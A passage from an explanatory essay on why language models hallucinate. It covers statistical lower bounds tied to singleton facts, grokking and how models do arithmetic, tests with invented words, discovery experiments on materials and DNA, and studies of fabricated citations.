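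The list of rules need not be finite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can also stop making errors with some infinite lists. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the result. An algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown formal language, one at a time, and after each must output a new valid string. If the candidate languages are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors, even in cases where no algorithm can identify the language. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's view that a rule need not cause endless errors. However, the result sets no limit on how many examples the algorithm may need first, and the original algorithm could stay accurate by keeping to a vanishingly small part of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that for some larger,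 uncountable collections, no algorithm is guaranteed to produce even one correct string.

### Learning addition from part of the table

Small networks provide a direct test, because researchers can choose which sums to train them on. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on tables of modular arithmetic with some entries left out. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within about a thousand training steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. They called this late improvement "grokking".

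Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A network that memorized those pairs perfectly and guessed the rest would get about 69% of all pairs wrong, but the trained network gave the correct answer for almost every pair it had not seen.

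The network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add numbers by adding their angles. A full turn corresponds to 113, so sums start again from zero when they reach 113. The network used several such circles, with the numbers spaced differently around each, and output the answer that best fit all of them.

As in the modulus example, no question in the training set directly gave the answer to another, and the remaining answers followed from the rule. But these experiments also show that fitting the examples is not enough to learn the rule. For a long time during training, the network correctly answered every question it had seen and did badly on the others. It was then a consistent learner with the wrong rule, which the finite-class guarantee allows because the network has so many candidate rules. The network eventually switched to the right rule with no new information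 in the data. Nanda and colleagues attributed the switch largely to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favors an economical solution over a memorized table.

### How language models add

Sums appear in a language model's training text among recipes, lawsuits and football scores, with no indication of which operation to learn. Researchers have therefore looked inside trained models to find out whether they do sums with one general procedure or many smaller ones.

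The evidence mostly suggests that language models do arithmetic using many small rules together. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, identified the parts of several language models that mattered for arithmetic and examined individual neurons in them. Many of the neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron was reliable, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

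In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 + 59. One path through the model estimated that the answer was around 92. Another determined the last digit, using the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The same last-digit component was also active in texts with no written sum, for example where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume.

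Other studies describe the parts differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers in circular form, much as the small networks do. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that models work digit by digit, with separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. These accounts are partly compatible, since a circle with ten positions is a natural way to track a last digit.

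For the singleton bound, it matters that the parts recur, and it makes little difference whether they amount to an algorithm. The sum 36 + 59 may be rare, but one pair in a hundred has a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, so a model is trained on thousands of examples of that part. Unlike a list of memorized answers, a bag of heuristics can therefore give the right answer to a sum that was not in the model's training data.

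Models can also get sums wrong in systematic ways. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, traced many errors to the order in which models write digits. A model writes the hundreds digit before the tens and units, so it must predict whether there will be a carry. They found that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which are two digits ahead of the hundreds. The model has to guess between 302 and 402. For two random numbers, the digits in a given column add up to 9 one time in ten, so looking one digit ahead is usually enough. With several numbers to add, carries are harder to predict and this method fails more often.

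The two numbers in the question determine the answer, so these errors do not come from missing information. More sums of the same kind may not remove them if the shortcut already fits nearly all of the training examples. Kalai and Vempala expected that different architectures and learning algorithms might reduce errors on systematic facts. Here even a change in procedure could help, because a model that wrote the digits from right to left, or worked through the carries before answering, would not have to predict the carries.

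The clearest failures occur when numbers are longer than those in training. Barman and colleagues compared models trained on addition up to a fixed number of digits. All were close to perfect within that range and collapsed beyond it. They also tried six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. One would expect this from a learner that had acquired something like quus.

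In another experiment, general-purpose models received the rule itself in the prompt, which described column addition as adding the last digits and the carry, recording the result, and repeating with the remaining digits. The models had to write out every step and then the sum. There were 100 problems at each length from 5 to 35 digits. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right sum for 90% of the five-digit problems and 39% of the 35-digit ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from Meta, fell from 82% to 0%.

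Part of this decline could come from slips in applying a rule that the model otherwise follows. A model that gets about 2% of digits wrong would get 90% of five-digit sums right and about 48% of 35-digit sums, not far above Qwen's 39%. The same calculation predicts about 25% for Llama, so its fall to zero must have some further cause. The written steps are stronger evidence against the idea that the models followed the rule. Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps. In the other 66, it reached the right answer some other way or despite a mistake.

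Barman and colleagues also tested knowing a formula separately from calculating with it. They used 214 pairs of school word problems; the two problems in each pair had the same structure but different stories and numbers. For example, a farmer who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 dollars, and the same formula gives the revenue of a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for the first problem in 191 pairs. It applied that formula correctly to the second problem in 181 of those pairs, but in only 90 after the researchers extended the scale of the numbers. In the other 101, it made an error in applying a formula it had already written correctly.

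The models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026 and had to calculate without tools, so the results don't measure what current systems can do. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that better training or a calculator might extend the range further. The results do show that a model can have all the information an answer requires, including the rule, and still get the answer wrong.

### Grammar and invented words

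In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko tested whether children knew the grammatical rule for forming plurals. She showed them a drawing of an imaginary creature, told them it was a wug, and asked what two of them would be called. The children could not have memorized the plural of a word Berko had made up, so those who answered "wugs" showed that they were applying a rule. The same method works for language models, whose training text is too large for anyone to be sure that it lacks a particular real word.

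*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes such a test in several languages, in which people and language models completed the same sentences with the plurals of 30 made-up words. The words were real ones with the first consonant changed, half with two syllables and half with three. The models' accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complicated its grammar is. The number of speakers is a rough proxy for the amount of text available for training, so the result fits a shortage of examples, the one statistical cause of error that the finite-class guarantee leaves open for systematic facts. If the models already had enough examples in every language, their remaining errors should follow the difficulty of the grammar instead.

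Irregular patterns are harder to apply to new words. In Spanish, "pongo" ("I put") shares its stem with "ponga" and "pongas", but not with "pones" ("you put"). *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares small transformers with 107 native speakers from an earlier experiment. The speakers saw two forms of an invented verb with different stems, such as "bus-" and "but-", and supplied a third form. The models did the same task after training on real verbs. They learned the irregular pattern, but none extended it to invented verbs as the speakers did.

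It is less clear that the models were wrong. An unseen sum has a correct answer regardless of what people think, but the correct forms of an invented verb are just the ones speakers would choose. The study is good evidence that models and people drew different rules from similar examples, an instance of Kripke's problem in real data. Few people would call an unexpected verb ending a hallucination, so the study is weaker evidence about falsehoods.

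A model might also pass a test with invented words because they resemble real ones. "Wug" looks like "bug" and "mug", and a model could copy their plurals without having a general rule. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a stricter test of the choice between "a" and "an". Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. The researchers found that a single direction in the space of these lists corresponds to the sound that determines the article. They then constructed artificial words that differed only in their position along that direction. A model that used the sound would switch from "a" to "an" as the position changed, but one that had memorized an article for each familiar word would not be expected to.

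### Mathematics and recall in 2026

By late 2026, the strongest language models could do mathematics far harder than sums. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The model also solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

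Models still guessed at facts they did not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and did not guess on the rest. If it had answered 60% of all questions correctly, for example, it would have answered about 24% wrongly.

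One would expect this contrast if errors on systematic facts were easier to remove than errors on arbitrary ones. A model can work on a mathematical problem for hours, trying several approaches and checking each step, because the problem contains the information needed to solve it. More thinking will not produce the birthday of someone the model has never read about.

Even so, the two results are only suggestive. They come from different versions of the model. The mathematics score is a share of all problems and does not separate wrong answers from abstentions, while the hallucination rate excludes every question the model got right. A model could answer almost every question correctly and still have a hallucination rate of 100% if it never abstained. AA-Omniscience also is not limited to facts that appeared once in training, so the model may have failed on some facts that it read many times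 and did not retain.

The models had also been through extensive post-training, so the lower bounds need not apply to them. Post-training may have affected the two results in opposite ways, by rewarding correct mathematics and by rewarding guesses. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave rates for other models in late October: 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These differences probably come more from how readily each model abstains than from how many facts it saw once, because the rate counts only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. A fairer comparison would ask a single base model, trained on data the researchers controlled, about sums and birthdays that had appeared equally often in that data.

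## Lunches and new materials: facts that the data make more or less likely

Many facts lie between the extremes of birthdays and sums, because the rest of the training text makes them more or less likely without determining them.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. A phone that predicts the next word is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a model trained on many such posts will learn to do the same. But if a model made up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them would be false.

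Kalai and Vempala treat lunches as arbitrary facts because other people's posts seldom help anyone work out what a stranger ate on a particular day. They exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, since someone who has had the same soup at the same café every day for a month will probably have it again tomorrow.

### The full bound of 2023

The simple form of the 2023 bound assumes perfect regularity. The full form allows for departures from it. With a probability of at least 1 − γ,

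err ≥ sr − δ − 3r·e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N)

It has two new symbols:

- s measures how far falsehoods outnumber facts. There are at most e^(−s) facts for every falsehood, so 10,000 falsehoods per fact give an s of about 9.2.
- r measures the departure from regularity. After training, no unseen claim is more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen claim. The same limit applies to how often a claim is expected to appear in text. Perfect regularity means r = 1.

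To calculate r in a simple case, let a "meal" be one person's lunch on one day. There are M meals, and the posts report each equally often. Each meal has K equally likely pairs of a food and a place, exactly one of which is true. After the training text has covered m meals, M − m of the MK − m unseen claims are true. The average unseen claim is therefore true with probability (M − m)/(MK − m), while a claim about an unseen meal is true with probability 1/K. Dividing the second probability by the first gives an r of about M/(M − m).

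If half of the meals are unseen, r is about 2, just as it was for birthdays when half had been published.

Suppose 3,950 people eat about 1.44 million lunches over a year and there are a million posts about these lunches, and let K be 10,000. By chance, about half of the lunches would go unmentioned, and the singleton rate would be about 0.5. With γ = 1%, the term containing r subtracts 6 percentage points and the last term subtracts 0.6. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore err at least 43% of the time. Its actual error rate would be close to 50%, so the bound is fairly tight.

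### One predictable eater

Suppose that one of the 3,950 people, Rosa, has lentil soup at the same café with probability 0.9, and that the training text includes enough of her lunches to make the habit clear. On a day that no post covers, the claim that she had the soup is true with probability 0.9, while the average unseen claim is true with a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. So r is about 9,000 when few meals have been seen and about 18,000 once half have been seen.

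With r at 18,000, the term containing it is about 540. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything, even about the other 3,949 people, although the model's errors about them have not changed.

The bound is useless even for a much weaker habit. If Rosa instead chose at random among 20 lunches near her office, r would be about 1,000 with half of the meals unseen. A model that knew all 20 would still be wrong about her unseen lunches 19 times out of 20. The 2025 theorem does better because it allows a separate set of plausible answers for each prompt. If only Rosa's 20 lunches count as plausible, there are 19 false answers, and the theorem subtracts 2/19, or about 11 percentage points. This guarantees an error rate of at least about 89% on her unseen lunches, provided that the model is calibrated and the text seldom contains answers like "I don't know".

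The 2023 proof shows why one person can have such a large effect. If the training text contains no falsehoods, the error rate is exactly the probability the model puts on unseen claims minus the probability it puts on unseen truths. Habits reduce errors only by increasing the probability the model puts on unseen truths.

To calculate that quantity, one would multiply the model's probability for each unseen claim by the claim's chance of being true, and add up the results. Kalai and Vempala replace this sum with an upper limit, the highest chance of truth that any unseen claim has. In a regular world this barely weakens the bound. With Rosa, it allows for a model that talks only about her soup and is right 90% of the time. Such a model would be badly calibrated. Rosa's unseen lunches make up only about 0.013% of posts, and a model that wrote about her as often as the posts do could gain no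 more than that from her habit, far less than the 90% the proof allows for.

The proof uses a similar limit again. Calibration constrains only averages over groups of claims with similar probabilities, so when a group contains both seen and unseen claims, a calibrated model can move some probability from the unseen claims to the seen ones. Kalai and Vempala's limit on this shift is the number of seen facts multiplied by the highest expected frequency of any unseen claim. Rosa's soup raises the limit for everyone, although her unseen lunches can add at most their own 0.013% to the shift.

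Excluding Rosa restores the bound, so the model must again err at least 43% of the time. The posts about her then count as containing no arbitrary fact, r goes back to 2, and the singleton rate falls by only about 0.01 percentage points.

The correction is larger when more eaters are predictable. If a fifth of all posts concern people like Rosa, excluding them lowers the singleton rate from 0.5 to 0.4 and the bound to about 33%. That bound covers only errors about other people. A model that reproduces the habits in their true proportions names the usual lunch 90% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases, so it gets about 19% of the predictable eaters' unseen lunches wrong. Its total error rate is then about 42%, compared with nearly 50% if nobody had habits. Kalai and Vempala likewise expect fewer hallucinations where many people are predictable, because a model may learn the patterns.

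This remedy requires someone to decide in advance which facts are predictable, and counting singletons does not help with that decision. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that regularity may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component". If the training text contains the post about Wilkins's sandwich, then she has eaten at Salumeria. If no post states this separately, it is an unseen claim that is certainly true. Excluding particular people would not help, because every post about a lunch has such implications. Keeping only full reports of who ate what, where and when would exclude the implied claims, but then the bound would cover only output in that form.

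### Innovation and inference

Das and Srivastava relate errors directly to innovation, the probability that a model puts on statements outside its training data. Let φ be the largest possible number of facts divided by the number of unseen claims. Under perfect regularity, with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

err ≥ innovation · (1 − φ/γ)

In the lunch example without Rosa, φ is about 1/10,000. If we ignore the small departure from regularity, there is a 99% chance that at least 99% of the model's innovation is false. The formula doesn't include the singleton rate or miscalibration. A developer can estimate innovation directly by checking how much of a model's output is missing from the training data.

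A second bound is weaker but holds with near certainty. If F is the largest possible number of facts, the error rate is at least innovation/(F + 1) with a probability of at least 1 − φ. Das and Srivastava prove this by considering two cases. If no unseen claim gets more than 1/(F + 1) of the innovation, the true claims, of which there are at most F, get at most F/(F + 1) of it, and the rest goes to false claims. If some claim gets more than 1/(F + 1), that claim is false with a probability of at least 1 − φ, which is enough to give the bound. With 1.44 million facts, this lower bound is less than a millionth of the innovation. The result rules out a model that innovates without ever erring, but it has little use as an estimate.

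Das and Srivastava show that when regularity holds only up to a factor r, rφ replaces φ in the first formula and in the confidence level of the second. For ordinary lunches with r = 2, the first formula still implies, with 99% probability, that at least 98% of innovation is false. With Rosa, rφ is about 1.8, and neither result guarantees anything.

When a rule determines which statements are true, a model can innovate without making errors. A model that wrote only correct inequalities missing from its training data would have an innovation rate of 100% and an error rate of zero. The framework, however, defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text produces with nonzero probability, so a correct inequality that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

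Das and Srivastava tested whether the link between innovation and error holds when the framework's assumptions fail. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They collected one set of human labels, and one set from each of four language models, on whether the generated texts could be reviews. In all five sets, the share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate.

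This is weak evidence about stronger models. A model that predicts each word from only the previous few often produces nonsense when it departs from its training text, whereas a modern language model can write any number of new reviews that would pass the test. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models. They also suggest feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

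### The discovery frontier

In this framework, a discovery is an unseen claim that turns out to be true. Under perfect regularity, any unseen claim is almost certainly false, so discoveries almost never occur. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues relax this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They divide the unseen claims into a frontier, where each claim has a probability between α and β of being true given the training data, and a much larger remainder, where regularity still holds.

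Let q be the average chance that a frontier claim the model outputs is true, weighted by how often the model outputs each claim. Every claim's chance lies between α and β, so q does too. On average, the model makes q discoveries for every 1 − q falsehoods on the frontier, so the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the ratio ranges from one discovery per nine falsehoods to one per falsehood. Rosa's soup, with a 0.9 chance of being true, would give nine discoveries per falsehood.

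This follows from the definition of the frontier. If the training data give a claim a 10% chance of being true, a learner that has only those data will be right about such claims one time in ten on average. A model can improve its ratio by choosing safer claims near β, but these tend to be less surprising. The ratio also leaves out any falsehoods beyond the frontier.

Uzunoglu and colleagues then relate discoveries to the singleton rate. Let D be the expected probability that the model puts on discoveries, and let the leakage ρ be the share of its unseen output that falls outside the frontier. Each of these bounds holds with a probability of at least 1 − γ:

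D ≤ β · (sr + δ + √(3 ln(3/γ)/N))

D ≥ α · (1 − ρ) · (sr − δ − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N))

Here, s measures the number of facts relative to the number of claims outside the frontier. The bounds also require that no group used to measure calibration contains both frontier claims and seen facts.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5, half of the unseen output leaks, and the other terms are negligible. The floor is then 1% of the model's output and the ceiling is 10%. About 20% of a calibrated model's output consists of unseen claims, so between 10% and 19% is false. Under the original bound, which allows for no discoveries, the figure would be about 20%.

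Singletons therefore matter for discoveries as well as for errors. They indicate how much of a calibrated model's output goes beyond the training data, and α, β and ρ limit how much of that new output can be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

Materials science gives some idea of how likely a guess at the frontier of knowledge is to be true. *Lang2Str* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to generate crystal structures. Of the structures it generated, 3.2% were stable, new and different from one another. Rejection sampling, which discards unsuitable candidates, raised this to about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the rest may have been duplicates or known materials rather than failures.

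Rules account for some of the difference between real and impossible materials. In many compounds, the positive and negative charges must balance. *Crystalyse* (2025) reports a test with 1,500 compositions that experiments had confirmed and 587 that were very unstable according to a materials database. A program that checked charge balance never classified an unstable composition as stable. Language models without such tools recognized 71% to 82% of the confirmed compositions but also accepted 304 to 330 of the unstable ones, more than half. However, charge balance is a poor guide to compounds made only of metals.

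### Experiments with materials and genes

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested their theory by training two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on data with different singleton rates. In the materials task, the model had to propose the exact chemical formula from a list of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

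The second task concerned gene regulation. Given a 200-base stretch of DNA and the desired changes in its activity in three types of human cell, the model had to find the single edit that produced those changes. The data came out after both models' knowledge cutoffs, so the researchers held out a random part of it for testing.

The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points while keeping the number of examples fixed. Each model first learned to answer directly, using 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA. It then trained on 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

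In both tasks, models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. This was true of both models, after both stages of training, and with one attempt or 16. The table shows the share of new materials for which gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula at least once in 16 attempts.

| Singleton rate in training | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
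| Without the crystal structure | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The structure helped the model, but the gain from singletons was about the same without it. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range, and the increase between 0% and 50% was not much larger than the measurement uncertainty. A success could include up to 15 wrong formulas, so the success rates do not measure how often a single answer was right.

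The experiments test the theory only loosely, because their singletons were not single facts. In the materials task, a singleton was a set of elements that occurred in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide contain the same elements, so a training set with both would have no singleton for hydrogen and oxygen, even if each formula appeared only once. In the DNA task, a singleton was a sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. This may be why gpt-oss-20b still found 21.3% of the new materials at a singleton rate of zero, where the theory would allow a well-calibrated model almost no discoveries. The model could also draw on what it had learned in pretraining.

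More reasoning when answering produced more discoveries but did not remove the advantage of singletons. Calibration error and estimated leakage stayed roughly constant as the singleton rate changed, so neither explains the trend.

Another possibility was that more singletons meant a greater variety of elements. To test this, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 sets of elements, and raised the singleton rate from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased. But with both totals fixed, raising the singleton rate also changes how the other examples are distributed. Each set of elements has two examples at a rate of 0%, while at 40%, 4,000 sets have one example each and the other 1,000 have six. Seeing six related materials together might make a chemical pattern easier to learn, which could account for some of the improvement. This control makes variety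 a less likely explanation, but does not show that singletons caused the gain.

The effect disappeared when gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once. Repetition increased discoveries at low singleton rates, but a single pass worked best at high rates. Under repetition, calibration error also rose with the singleton rate, as the theory would require for calibration error to weaken the trend. Miao and Kearns had reduced hallucination by up to 40% by repeating a small part of the training data, but left open whether this would harm a model's ability to apply rules. The materials results suggest that repetition can reduce discoveries, although they come from repeating every example rather than a small part of the data.

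Singletons from one field sometimes helped in the other. When the researchers added DNA examples to the materials data, models generally discovered more materials as the singleton rate of the DNA examples increased, though not at every step. Models trained only on DNA found far fewer materials, and the DNA singleton rate made no difference for them.

The theory also predicts that discoveries and falsehoods rise together. They did when gpt-oss-20b answered questions about unseen materials from the same database copy as the training data. On the newer materials, however, 98% to 99% of its output was unseen at every singleton rate, so more discoveries meant fewer falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the data, since the newer materials contained a noticeably different mix of elements. The bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the training data,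 so the theorems do not strictly cover the headline gains on new materials. The experiment also counted any new formula that differed from the recorded one as a "falsehood", even if it described a real material with the required properties.

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) reports, across several models and benchmarks, a related trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy in the models' components and internal representations. Because of this trade-off, current models could produce more hallucinations per discovery than the data require. The frontier ratio, by contrast, would apply even to an ideal learner with the same data.

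### Whether discoveries are a third kind of fact

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that discoveries are neither arbitrary nor systematic. If they were systematic, the number of times a model had seen each fact would not matter. They think discoveries often come from abductive reasoning, in which a scientist proposes a plausible explanation before there is enough evidence to establish it.

This describes how people make discoveries, whereas Kalai and Vempala's distinction concerns whether the training data determine what is true. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. Finding it may have taken bold guesses, but it is still a systematic fact by Kalai and Vempala's definition because its correctness follows from known mathematics.

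Their view fits new materials better. When gpt-oss-20b, trained only on singletons, received only the list of elements, it found the recorded formula within 16 attempts for 13.9% of the materials tested. The success rate would be much lower if formulas were as arbitrary as birthdays, and much higher if the model had a rule that determined them. But the stability of a material follows from the laws of physics, so a learner that knew those laws and had enough computing time could settle many cases that are uncertain for a language model today.

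A claim's place on the frontier therefore depends partly on the learner, and a scale describes it better than a third category does. Lunches alone cover most of that scale, from a 1 in 10,000 chance for a stranger's meal to 90% for Rosa's soup.

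## Paper and book titles: patternless facts that are repeated

Nobody can work out the title of a paper they have never come across. Knowing its author, year and subject narrows the choice but still leaves far too many plausible titles. Titles are therefore arbitrary facts, like birthdays. Invented references were among the first hallucinations to attract wide attention, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing nonexistent court cases.

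Kalai and Vempala nevertheless argue that their bound does not require a model to invent titles. The bound depends on how often facts occur exactly once, and titles are usually repeated. People publish papers to have them noticed, and later papers cite them. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several publication indexes, which compete to be complete. Kalai and Vempala expect exceptions for very recent papers, such as those published within the last day.

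By a rough calculation, if a training text mentions each paper ten times on average and the mentions are independent, it leaves out only about one paper in 22,000. The singleton rate is equally low.

However, an average can hide large differences between papers. Suppose a text contains 31 million references, with an average of 30 to each of a million well-known papers and an average of one to each of a million obscure papers. The text would omit about 37% of the obscure papers, but the singleton rate would be only about 1.2%, because most references are to well-known papers. A calibrated base model that wrote references in the same proportions would have to invent about 1.2% of them. A user who asked only about obscure papers would see a much larger share of invented references.

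### How often models invent references

On 9 May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web, and each gave a wrong title and a wrong year. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007.

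A dissertation's title normally appears in a library catalogue and on its author's CV, so this one may well have occurred several times in the models' training text. But nobody counted how often it did, and one question is not enough to establish why the models failed.

Larger studies show that the problem is common. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. They searched four indexes for every title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented the paper 21.3% of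 the time.

These rates are far above the 1.2% in the example, but they do not refute Kalai and Vempala, who argue that missing information does not force a calibrated base model to invent many references. Models may still invent them for other reasons. Most of the models in the study were post-trained assistants, and the prompt asked for a complete reference. Also, 50 of the 69 passages were originally published with an invented reference, so some may have no real paper that fits.

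Those 50 passages also show that copying fakes from training text seldom explained the ones the models produced. The models' titles bore little resemblance to the published fakes, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases.

### Invented references and citation counts

If models fail on titles that rarely appear in their training data, they should do better with papers that are often cited. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checking the 100 results by hand. Nineteen of the papers did not exist. For the other 81, the similarity between the generated record and the real one had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the generated records matched the real ones nearly word for word.

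Niimi also reported that the more cited half of the 100 records was more accurate than the rest. This comparison is less informative because it apparently included the invented papers, which have no citations and so would fall into the less cited half. The correlation excludes them, but it therefore measures only how well the model described the real papers it named.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models in four fields. The share that he could not match to a real paper ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The real papers had been cited a median of 359 to 1,133 times, depending on the model. These counts may partly reflect the prompts, which asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, so even a model that knew every paper equally well would have chosen famous ones.

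The effect of prompt wording fits the frequency explanation better. Every model invented more references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1% overall) than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). The rate for the whole dataset, which included other prompts, was about 42%. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar trend by publication year. Of the references that models dated to 2000, 27.61% were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations, but the newest may also be missing from a model's training data altogether because they appeared after the data ended.

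A better design is to choose the papers in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, with 931 papers that were popular, little cited or recent. They gave three models the title and first author of each paper and asked for the full reference. Although the models could search the web, the share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Most of the recent papers were published after the models' training data ended, so this gap mainly shows that search did not make up for missing information. It is little evidence about papers that were in the training data but that a model cannot recall.

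Two further results suggest that models combine memorized details with guesses. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Models trained on similar text can memorize the same paper but are unlikely to invent the same title independently. Topaz and colleagues found that when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors in only 51.7%. Typically, the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. Scientific prose often names only a paper's first author, as in "Smith et al.", so training text would repeat that name more often than the coauthors' names.

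Measurement errors can obscure these patterns. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an audit that reported 17.0% of references in 50 survey papers as untraceable. Some of the references that seemed invented were fragments of tables, or identifiers that a program broke when it extracted text from a PDF. Naser's references came directly from the models, but when he rechecked 75 that his program had classified as invented, eight were real.

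The main difficulty is that a citation count only approximates how often a paper appears in the training text. When a model gives the wrong title for a little-cited paper, the paper may be missing from that text, or the model may have been trained on several mentions of it without retaining them, and the error doesn't show which. Post-training complicates this further, because two models with the same knowledge may differ in how readily they guess.

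In the study by Topaz and colleagues, each developer's smallest model named the fewest verifiable papers. The share of papers that could be verified was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it was 0.9% with 8 billion parameters and 12.9% with 235 billion. If the models in a family learned from similar text, missing information cannot explain these gaps. But their training may have differed in other ways, and Topaz and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

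### Facts that a model reads but does not retain

Kalai and Vempala suggest that language models may invent references because their capacity is limited. A model may have many more parameters than there are papers, but the same parameters must also hold everything else it has learned.

An experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Guo and Li (2026) describe in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolates this cause better than studies of real references can. Pan and colleagues generated 400,000 fictional profiles and controlled how often each person appeared in training. For people who appeared four times, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, answered only about 40% of questions correctly, and a model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. Both models wrote grammatical profiles of these people with false details.

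None of these people was a singleton, so the singleton rate cannot explain the errors. The larger model did better with the same number of appearances, which suggests that limited capacity caused some of the errors. But four appearances may also have been too few for either model to learn a fact, even one it had the capacity to store.

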